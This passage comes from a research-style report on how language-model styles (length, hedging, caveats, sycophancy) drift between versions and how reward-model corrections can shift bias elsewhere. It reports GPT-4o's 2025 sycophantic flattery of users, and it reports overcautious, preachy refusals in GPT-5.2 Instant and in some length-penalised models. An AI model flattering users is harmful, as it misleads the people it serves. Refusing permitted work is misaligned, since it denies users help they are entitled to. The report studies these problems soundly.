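Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, should stay fixed. However, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that the same temperature may not produce comparable randomness in different services.

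Whether reasoning is on or off can matter even more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice even when 75% of the advice was harmful, and differed only at 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured traits such as compliance with harmful requests, not style, but reasoning could plausibly hide a change in hedging too, so it makes sense to compare versions with reasoning both on and off.

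### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts to an old and a new version, and the new answers are 40 tokens longer on average. The difference varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 180 tokens. The standard error of the average is 180/√200, or about 12.7, and the 95% interval is:

40 ± 1.96 × 12.7, or about 15 to 65 tokens

The answers have very probably become longer, but the tester can't say whether the increase is slight or substantial.

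This calculation uses the difference in length for each prompt. If the tester ignored the pairing, and the lengths within each version had a standard deviation of 250 tokens, the interval would run from −9 to 89 tokens, which includes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts, such as a question about tax law, get long answers from both versions, and subtracting one length from the other removes that shared variation.

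Some of the variation comes from randomness in the answers. Suppose this accounts for 20,000 of the total variance of 32,400 (180²), and real differences between prompts account for the other 12,400. The tester could then spend 800 answers per version in two ways:

- Four answers to each of the 200 prompts would narrow the interval to about ±18 tokens.
- One answer to each of 800 prompts would narrow it to about ±12.

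Adding new prompts improves precision more because it averages out both kinds of variation. Kaplan similarly found that most of the noise in judged answers came from the model, not the AI judge, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge would have.

Testers still need to repeat some runs to measure how much a version differs from itself. In what Kaplan calls a null test, the tester collects two sets of answers from the same version and compares them as if they came from different versions. The difference should be close to zero. If two runs of the old version differ by 30 tokens on average, a 40-token difference between versions is weak evidence of drift.

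Kaplan also checks that the test can detect a change of known size. For length, a tester could ask the old version for answers 10% longer and see whether the test detects the increase. Finding no significant change doesn't mean nothing changed. An interval from −20 to 30 tokens, for example, is compatible with an increase of up to 30 tokens.

Similar prompts can make a result look more certain than it is. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so the 180 prompts are not independent. If answers to paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts provide about as much information as 51 unrelated ones. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions when calculating uncertainty, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends grouping replies by conversation for the same reason.

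A real difference in style can still be too small to matter. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) judge the size of differences against variation in human writing. They gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue, and compared the continuations with what the human authors had written next. They then scaled each difference by how much style varied between the two parts of the human texts. On average, the second parts of the human texts were noticeably more informational and less conversational than the first.

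### What to count

Each habit needs its own measure, and each measure has its own problems:

| Habit | Measure | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens or words per answer | Two versions may split text into tokens differently |
| Slow starts | Words before the answer | Readers may disagree about where the answer begins |
| Expressed doubt | Weakeners per 100 words | "May" can also give permission or name a month |
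| Caveats | Caveats per 100 words | They have no fixed wording, so a word list misses many |
| Apology | Share of refusals, corrections and other replies that contain one | A single total mixes sympathy with admissions of error |

Changes in length make the other counts harder to interpret. If an answer grows from 200 words with 3 hedges to 320 words with 4, the number of hedges rises but their rate falls from 1.5 to 1.25 per 100 words. A reader who finds each hedge irritating may notice the extra one, while a reader comparing the general tone may find the new answer more direct. Testers should report the counts, lengths and rates.

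None of these figures shows which claims the hedges apply to. If the extra 120 words are examples added after "you should probably wait", the advice is as tentative as before.

The method of averaging can also change the result. If a 20-word answer contains one weakener and a 480-word answer contains four, their rates are 5 and about 0.8 per 100 words. Averaging these rates gives 2.9, which describes a typical answer. Pooling the answers gives five weakeners in 500 words, or 1 per 100, which describes a typical stretch of text. A tester should choose one method before looking at the data. The choice of unit also mattered for apologies, whose association with hostility reversed between single replies and whole models.

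### Checking the word list or the judge

People should check a sample of the counts from each version, because a new version may express doubt in different words from the old one. The checkers should not know which version wrote the answers.

Suppose both versions use 2 weakeners per 100 words, but the new one often writes "my read is" where the old one wrote "I think". If the word list catches 90% of the old version's weakeners and 60% of the new one's, the measured rates will be 1.8 and 1.2, and hedging will seem to have fallen by a third when it hasn't changed. Developers can cause the same error by banning phrases. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* notes that a ban can change the words without changing the judgment behind them.

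A language-model judge can recognise unfamiliar wording, but the tester needs to know how well it agrees with people or with other judges. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. Guo's two language-model labellers reached a κ of 0.85 when sorting the criticisms in paper reviews into categories. Manner tends to be harder to judge. In *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), different judges scored how closely replies kept to an assistant's usual manner, and κ was only 0.42. The judges mostly agreed on which replies were more assistant-like (a rank correlation of 0.75) but often gave them different scores.

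A biased judge can still detect a change. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after, unless the change is entirely of a kind the judge can't detect. A bias cancels if the judge scores every answer half a point too high for hedging. It doesn't cancel if the judge gives longer answers higher scores for the same amount of hedging and the new version writes longer answers. Since length often changes between versions, a tester should check the judge on pairs of equally hedged answers that differ in length.

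### GPT-4 in 2023

The classic version comparison is Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which tested dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. These models are long obsolete, but the study shows how misleading a change in length can be. The researchers left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1. On two maths tasks, GPT-4's answers almost disappeared:

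| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? Mean characters | 638.3 | 3.9 |
| Is this number prime? Accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers": mean characters | 2,163.5 | 10.0 |
| Counting "happy numbers": accuracy | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The prompts told the model to reason step by step. The March version did, while the June version usually gave only a final answer, such as "No". The shorter answers therefore left out working the model needed rather than padding. The June version called almost every number composite, which would score about 50% without any arithmetic because half of the numbers were prime.

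GPT-3.5's answers, by contrast, became about 22% longer on the prime-number task and more than 60% longer on the other, and its accuracy rose on both. Some of its longer answers hit the token limit before reaching a conclusion.

Two-thirds of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers differed between March and June. Chance can't explain a change this large, because a single version disagreed with itself at rates of only 2.8% and 7.0%, according to figures quoted by Kaplan. But a maths test with instructions to show the working is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 had become more or less wordy in conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They can't link the change to preference data, because OpenAI did not explain how it had updated the models.

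*Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023) compared two versions of ChatGPT released three weeks apart, along with GPT-4. It notes that the best level of detail in a maths answer can depend on the user's mathematical background.

### Finding where a difference comes from

Guo's study of paper reviews is a good example of a controlled version comparison, although it measures verdicts more than style. Each model rated the same 24 conference submissions from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as accepting the paper. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of them, while Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. Rerunning either model moved at most one paper between acceptance and rejection.

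Guo then checked whether the prompt or the program was responsible:

| Share of papers accepted | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82% | 12% |
| Without a sentence about calibrating scores | 95% | 21% |
| Told that about 30% of papers get in | 92% | 12% |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% |

The gap varied in size but never disappeared. It also appeared in Guo's larger preregistered test, where the accept share fell by 52 points on 183 randomly drawn papers.

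To see where the gap came from, Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the other's critiques as well as its own. Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowered the accept share by an average of 35 points across the two scorers, though the drop varied with the scorer. The drop was also 35 points when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the scoring.

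Guo also had every critique rewritten in a neutral template that kept the technical content and removed evaluative wording. The drop shrank from 35 points to 24, so roughly a third of it depended on wording and the rest on content. Opus 5.5's rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. According to a check by GPT-6.1 Sol, the papers supported 83% of Opus 5.5's criticisms and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

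Researchers could use the same design to study hedging by rewriting both versions' answers in the same neutral wording, then testing whether readers still have different levels of confidence in them. This would separate a change in tone from a change in content, but it wouldn't identify the training that caused either one, just as Guo's experiment doesn't for Opus.

### Changes within a single conversation

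A model's style can also change during a long conversation without any update. Ding and colleagues studied this using recordings of real programming sessions, one of them 1,242 turns long. They saved copies of the conversation at 12 points, asked the model unrelated questions in each copy, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copies so that the questions could not affect the session.

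As a control, the same model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. It typically replied that it had no preferences, whereas after the real session it chose Python. Of the 23 models tested, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change often appeared early in the session and didn't grow steadily as the session got longer.

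Ding and colleagues also counted hedges with a word list. Because the list includes phrases such as "as an AI" and "I don't have", it mostly measures whether a model disclaims having preferences, not whether it doubts its factual claims. In chat without tools, the long sessions also led some models to write much longer answers and follow a requested format less closely.

An assistant's style can change during a long conversation, but most tests that compare versions use fresh conversations. Someone who works in the same chat for hours may notice such a change and mistake it for a model update. Two versions that write alike in a fresh chat may also change at different rates as the chat continues. A thorough test would include both short and long conversations, with the same earlier messages for each version.

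### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is unusual because the company published an account of how user feedback may have changed the model's style. The change was in sycophancy rather than length or hedging. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

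The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as expected and had changed its system prompt to limit the problem. On 28 April, OpenAI began returning to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. So within five days, a person using "GPT-4o" could have received responses from the old model, the new one, and the new one with a changed system prompt.

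OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

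A small change in the weights can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a plain one, while the user-feedback reward scores it 0.5 higher:

- With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall.
- With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 higher.

Under the formula given earlier, with β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by about 0.55 in the first case and 1.22 in the second. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

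Thumbs ratings differ from the comparisons used in most preference tuning because the user judges one answer instead of choosing between two. They can carry similar biases, and OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible and comes from people who could see the training, but the company did not publish a controlled experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs ratings.

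OpenAI's tests before the launch understandably missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Testing whether people like a model can't reveal that a habit they initially enjoy is a problem, and the same may be true of answers that look thorough because they are long.

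### GPT-5.3 Instant and caveats

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) says that users had found the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, overly cautious or preachy, especially on sensitive topics. OpenAI also acknowledged that the older model could come across as "cringe", with phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." The new version was meant to refuse less often, add fewer caveats and cut moralising preambles.

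The announcement gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but no figures for caveats, preambles or length. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) repeats the claim about caveats without adding a measurement. Neither document explains what OpenAI changed in training, so the improvement could have come from new preference data, different demonstrations, revised safety training or something else.

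OpenAI published answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, so readers can count the words themselves. One prompt asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant writes roughly 185 words about what it can and cannot do before it starts on the physics. GPT-5.3 Instant offers to help at once and lists the details it needs.

The measured improvement depends on where one considers the answer to begin. GPT-5.3 Instant starts setting up the calculation after six words, but its first formula comes after roughly 125, only a third fewer than in the older model's response. The text before the formula is also more useful, since it is mostly questions about things like the arrow's speed and mass, while the older model's text explains the model's restrictions.

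In another prompt, the user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. OpenAI presents the new answer as an improvement because it drops the opening line "you're not broken, and it's not just you". The new answer still reassures the user, though more softly. Its first sentence says that the difficulty usually isn't due to something being wrong with people, and later it adds that the user might not be the problem and that this is not a personal failure. The new answer is also longer, at about 480 words compared with about 340.

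OpenAI chose these examples to show the new model at its best, and the model may behave differently on other prompts. The archery example supports the claim about defensive preambles. In the dating example, the answer lost its annoying opening but became longer, so "fewer caveats" and "shorter" should be treated as separate claims.

### What complaints can show

Complaints can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test. OpenAI said that feedback had prompted its changes to GPT-5.3 Instant, and no word list would have included "Stop. Take a breath." until people objected to it. But a count of complaints doesn't measure how often a model behaves that way, because satisfied users have less reason to post and a new release prompts more discussion.

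People also complain about things other than the model's answers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts before and after model releases. Claude 4 had the most favourable reception in the study, and Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release with an adverse one. One complaint about Claude 4.1 was that usage limits cut people off in the middle of a task. Posts about Gemini 2.5 mixed comments on the model with comments on Google's smart-home devices, in-car software and other products. A fall in opinion after a release may therefore have little to do with how the new version writes.

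Reviews are more specific but have a similar limit. *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant*, a review in Tom's Guide, found the model "less eager to impress you with volume" and easier to use. This is the experience of one person who knew the version was new. Showing how much shorter the answers were would require a blind comparison on fixed prompts.

### Measurements of newer models

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and said that its answers were less wordy and less heavily formatted, with fewer emojis and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. The most precise figures in the announcement, 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines than the older model, come from one answer to a user who wanted a talkative colleague to be quiet. One example can't show how much shorter the model's answers are in general. In the caption that gives these figures, OpenAI concedes that the older model's answer was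 more complete, particularly about what not to say. It prefers the shorter answer because the question was casual, which is reasonable.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide the best independent evidence in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit they have since updated to cover models released in 2026. They sent 500 English prompts from Arena conversations to several versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each answer with GPT-4o's and pick the one that showed more of a trait, such as verbosity or politeness.

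Their score for a trait works out as the share of prompts on which the tested model showed more of it than GPT-4o, minus the share on which it showed less. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall difference. These are the results for OpenAI's chat models:

| Compared with GPT-4o | More verbose | More polite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.23 |

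GPT-5-Chat was somewhat more verbose than GPT-4o, while GPT-5.1-Chat was less verbose than GPT-4o on nearly every prompt. GPT-5.3-Chat was more verbose than GPT-5.1-Chat but still less verbose than GPT-4o. ChatGPT's style changed more between versions than Claude's or Gemini's did. Answers did not get steadily longer, and the largest change was towards shorter ones.

The score shows how consistently one model is wordier than another, but an answer that is 10 words longer could count as much as one that is 500 words longer. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.2, so it can't be used to test OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3 Instant has fewer caveats than its predecessor. The models raised ethical considerations to a fairly similar extent, but the prompts came from general conversation, whereas the complaints about preachiness mostly concerned sensitive topics.

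Findeis and colleagues also applied the method to the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick discussed earlier. They compared the experimental version's Arena answers with the public version's answers to the same prompts. The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, meaning it was wordier almost every time. It scored 0.95 for enthusiasm but only −0.03 for acknowledging its limitations or uncertainty. Meta's tuning of that version seems to have gone with a large increase in length and almost no change in expressed doubt.

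People's votes don't explain why later ChatGPT models became less verbose. In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that voters tended to favour the more verbose answer (0.16 on the same scale) and the more confident one (0.10), and slightly disfavoured answers that acknowledged more uncertainty (−0.05). A model trained only on votes like these should have become wordier. OpenAI may have used different raters, penalised length, changed the demonstrations or given the model new instructions, but it has not said which.

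## Can these habits be trained away without creating others?

Developers can train an assistant to give shorter answers, but the training may change other things too. In the clearest experiment so far, a penalty on length shortened a small model's answers and also made the model more confident and less accurate.

Most remedies target length, which is the easiest of the four habits to measure. Some, like the balanced datasets and rewritten pairs described earlier, change the preference data. Others change the training objective or the reward model.

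### Putting a price on length

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed price for every token from the reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · ℓ(y)

Here ℓ(y) is the length of the answer and α is the penalty per token. In the earlier worked example, the reward model added 0.002 per token, so a penalty of 0.002 would cancel the bonus and leave the mean length at 200 tokens. A penalty of 0.004 would cut it to 128.

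The right length penalty is hard to find because reward models score on different scales. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of several reward models that they used to rank language models. With one reward model, the penalty made no difference to how easily prompting a model to be wordier could raise its win rate. With another, the penalty was so large that the ranking's correlation with an established leaderboard fell from 0.89 to 0.72.

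DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues put the price into the loss. With a price on length, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^((r − αℓ)/β). Solving for r and comparing a winning answer w with a losing answer l gives this loss:

−log σ( β · log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) + α · (ℓ(w) − ℓ(l)) )

When the preferred response is longer, the last term already accounts for part of its win, so training does less to make that response more likely. Training does more when the preferred response is shorter.

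This made answers shorter but may also have made them worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that on the Reddit summaries, at β = 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but the later paper estimates that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, and the changes elsewhere were within the margin of error.

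SimPO, a variant of DPO from Meng and colleagues, divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. The same small change to every token's log-probability therefore no longer raises a long answer's score more than a short one's. SimPO also drops the comparison with the starting model, and its published results don't separate the effect of the division from that of the method's other changes.

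### Correcting the reward model

A developer can also try to remove the preference for length from the reward itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs that together have to predict the raters' choices:

r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + r_length(x, y)

Training pushes the second output to correlate with length and the first not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output.

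To check whether this helped, Chen and colleagues trained many assistants and compared those whose answers were about equally long. The assistants trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the latter were trained with a length penalty or a cap on rewards. A stronger KL penalty also limited how much longer answers became, but those assistants stayed closer to the starting model and scored lower.

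Other groups have had less success with ODIN, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. When Bu and colleagues tried it, their ODIN assistant won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected one and lost 31%. Its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261), which could have counted against it if the judge favoured length. In another group's test, the ODIN assistant did worse than the model it was trained from, which suggests that the training run may have failed.

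Bu and colleagues also found that suppressing length on every prompt, whether by balancing the data or by separating length as in ODIN, more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. Their own method keeps the length output but weights it according to the prompt. In a single run, the resulting assistant won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens. Adjusting the weight of length to the prompt seems more sensible than removing length altogether, since a detailed plan needs more text than an answer about boiling an egg.

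Huang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They then estimate r̂(ℓ), the typical score of an answer of length ℓ, and subtract it. The corrected difference between answers A and B is:

r(A) − r(B) − ( r̂(ℓ(A)) − r̂(ℓ(B)) )

Suppose answer A has 300 words and scores 2.1, while answer B has 150 words and scores 1.8. If the typical scores for those lengths are 1.9 and 1.4, A is 0.2 above its typical score and B is 0.4 above, so B now ranks higher. To estimate the typical score at each length, Huang and colleagues fit a line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length.

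The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by about three points on average across 33 reward models. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose the winning and losing answers for DPO. These are the results for two language models with the same reward model, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate:

| | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: characters | Gemma 2 9B: win rate | Gemma 2 9B: characters |
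|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| DPO, original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| DPO, fixed price on length | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| DPO, corrected scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

The corrected scores worked best, though the simple length penalty achieved most of the same gain. Both also reduced the drop that DPO caused in the models' average score on eight other benchmarks.

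The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average. If they are better, the correction also removes credit they deserve, as the style-adjusted rankings may. Huang and colleagues therefore include a setting that controls how much of the estimated bonus to subtract.

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions to maths problems and over concise ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They remove it from every answer before the final scoring step:

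h′ = h − (p · h) p

In the oldest of the five reward models tested, the method cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method can also correct a reward model that penalises length too much, because it removes the model's response to verbosity in either direction.

Removing a direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues tested this with labels of low, medium or high confidence, measuring how closely the label a reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy on the question. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of each direction left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

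The method didn't work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not use it to stop reward models favouring agreement with users' wrong answers without side effects, such as less agreement with right answers. The models apparently represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one direction affects both.

### A length penalty that hurt accuracy

For *Reward Bias Substitution*, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent reward model and charged for length:

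r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting from different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps and used general requests. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA, the models also stated the probability that each answer was right.

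| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Telling right answers from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row uses the same scale as Steyvers and colleagues' study, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With the larger penalty, the models were more confident, less accurate, and worse at signalling which answers to trust. Training without a penalty left all these measures close to the starting model's, so the penalty, not preference tuning in general, caused the damage.

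A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have considered this a success. The paper calls the outcome "bias substitution", where suppressing one bias in a reward moves the optimisation pressure onto another.

The proposed explanation is that hedging uses tokens. At λ = 8, removing a ten-token phrase of doubt raises the score by 0.8 points, plus whatever the reward model was deducting for sounding unsure. This fits the evidence that reward models favour confident wording, but the researchers did not test it directly. They suggest checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers when comparing answers of equal length to the same prompt.

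The explanation also accounts for only part of the result. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the larger one. Most of that 0.19 increase came from a 0.15 fall in accuracy, and the other 0.04 came from a rise in confidence. It isn't obvious why an incentive to drop hedges would make a model worse at answering factual questions, such as who wrote a novel. The researchers think refusals are an unlikely cause, but they did not count them.

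The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is clearly below the unpenalised models' accuracy but very wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

There was also little added length to correct. Training without a penalty added only about 12 tokens to the starting model's answers, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. The smaller penalty undid that growth, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were not clearly distinguishable from chance. Clear damage appeared when the larger penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment is therefore better evidence against penalizing length heavily than against correcting a modest length bias.

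A length penalty can also shift the pressure to other habits. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study in which Miao and colleagues trained three other models with the kind of penalty that Singhal and colleagues had used. Late in training, the models' win rates fell and the researchers noticed overcautious refusals. They did not compare refusal rates with those of unpenalised models, so the evidence that the penalty caused the refusals is only suggestive. Still, a length penalty may not make every model more confident.

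Penalising length might also increase sycophancy, because agreeing with someone may take fewer words than criticising them tactfully. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 model replies to posts from the advice forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the models did not become significantly more likely to change their answers when users objected.

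### Why other habits move too

The formula for the best policy shows why it is hard to change length alone. In the earlier worked example, the per-token bonus divided by β was k = 0.02, and mean length rose by k times the variance of length. The mean of every other feature correlated with length also changes, by k times that feature's covariance with length.

Suppose the number of hedges in the starting model's answers has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 with length. If length has a standard deviation of 60 tokens, the covariance is 0.4 × 60 × 1 = 24. The length bonus then adds 0.02 × 24 = 0.48 hedges to the average answer, even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on hedging.

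Cancelling the bonus removes those hedges. A penalty twice the size of the bonus leaves the average answer with 0.48 fewer hedges than before training. If the reward model also gives lower scores to expressions of doubt, the number of hedges falls further. Losing empty hedges is harmless, but neither the penalty nor the reward model's score depends on whether the doubt was justified.

### What a fixed test cannot show

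Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it picks the better of two. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such a test can't always show whether the correction removed a bias or replaced it with another.

The proof imagines a reward model that adds up an answer's length, some other superficial feature such as formatting, and its real quality. The correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed test set, the three features are unrelated. The corrected reward model is then used to train four different starting models, which differ only in how length relates to the other features in their own answers:

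| Correlation of length with formatting | Correlation of length with quality | Effect on formatting | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Cure |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Falls | Falls slightly | Displaced bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model and the same test answers, so their test scores are identical. They would be identical even if the testers knew the real quality of every answer. The cases differ in the answers that each trained model later writes, which aren't in the test set.

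The theorem shows that such cases can exist, but not how often they occur. Fixed tests still have some predictive value. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated at 0.75 with how well they selected answers and at 0.61 with how well PPO worked. The theorem also doesn't apply when the test answers come from the starting model. Researchers can then estimate the effect of training by giving high-scoring answers more weight, though this is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

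A second theorem is that testers can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing models trained with and without the correction, if they measure real quality and every superficial feature that matters. This is true almost by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by those measurements. In practice, real quality is hard to measure, and testers may not know which features matter.

### Testing two remedies again

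The researchers also retested two of the remedies described above, the score correction from Huang and colleagues and the edited activations from Fein and colleagues. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and the researchers took the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without the correction. Choosing the best of many answers takes less compute than training but only roughly approximates it.

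The score correction worked as intended across the whole set of answers, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, that average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school maths problems, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

Correcting a reward model's scores for length can introduce a bias against longer answers, because the correction is fitted to answers to many different prompts. Suppose questions about history tend to get long answers with high scores, while arithmetic questions get short answers with low scores. The fitted trend between length and score then partly reflects the difference between the questions. That difference is irrelevant when choosing among answers to one prompt, but subtracting the trend can still penalise the longer of two answers about history, even if the reward model originally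 scored them equally.

The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. For two of the five reward models, the answers chosen with corrected scores won slightly less than half of their AlpacaEval comparisons with the original choices. For two others they won slightly more than half, and for the fifth there was no clear difference. On the maths problems, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

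Editing the activations did better. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four of them. The fifth model's win rate was only 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth, who helped develop this method, also worked on the retest, so an independent comparison would be useful. The retest also used one untuned setting for the score correction, as the correction's designers had, and some reward models might have done better with another.

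The retest does not contradict the good DPO results from Huang and colleagues, because it used a different procedure. But it shows that a remedy can pass the check it was designed for and still fail to remove, or even increase, the bias that affects which answers win.

### What evidence of success would look like

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published works on correcting biases in preference tuning. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not check enough other habits to rule out that the bias had shifted to another habit. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the remedy's effect on answer quality. None of the 30 gave enough evidence to confirm that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere, and none measured the resulting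 assistant's confidence.

Many of the remedies may have worked, even though this hasn't been confirmed. The standard for confirming it is also high, because no list of superficial features can be complete. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that researchers claim only to have found no substitution among the features they measured.

Its checklist for a new remedy has four main items:

1. **Check the answers that result.** Train an assistant with the corrected reward, or use the reward to choose among many answers, and measure the change in quality. The judge should not share the reward's own criteria.
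2. **Measure habits that the remedy does not target.** These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. **Report the spread of the reward scores before and after.** Halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. An apparent cure for length may therefore just be weaker training.
4. **Try at least two unrelated starting models.** The theorem shows that the same correction can help one and harm another.

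The paper recommends applying the correction at several strengths if quality falls. An improvement at half strength suggests that the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something that made the answers better. The GRPO experiment meets the first two items reasonably well, but it doesn't meet the fourth because it used only one starting model.

The checklist would also suit attempts to remove hedges or apologies, where side effects could matter just as much. For example, a model trained to use fewer caveats may also omit warnings that readers need.

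### Asking for a different style

Developers can also tell an assistant how to write without changing how the reward scores length. They describe the behaviour they want in public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI's API has a verbosity setting for requesting shorter or longer answers.

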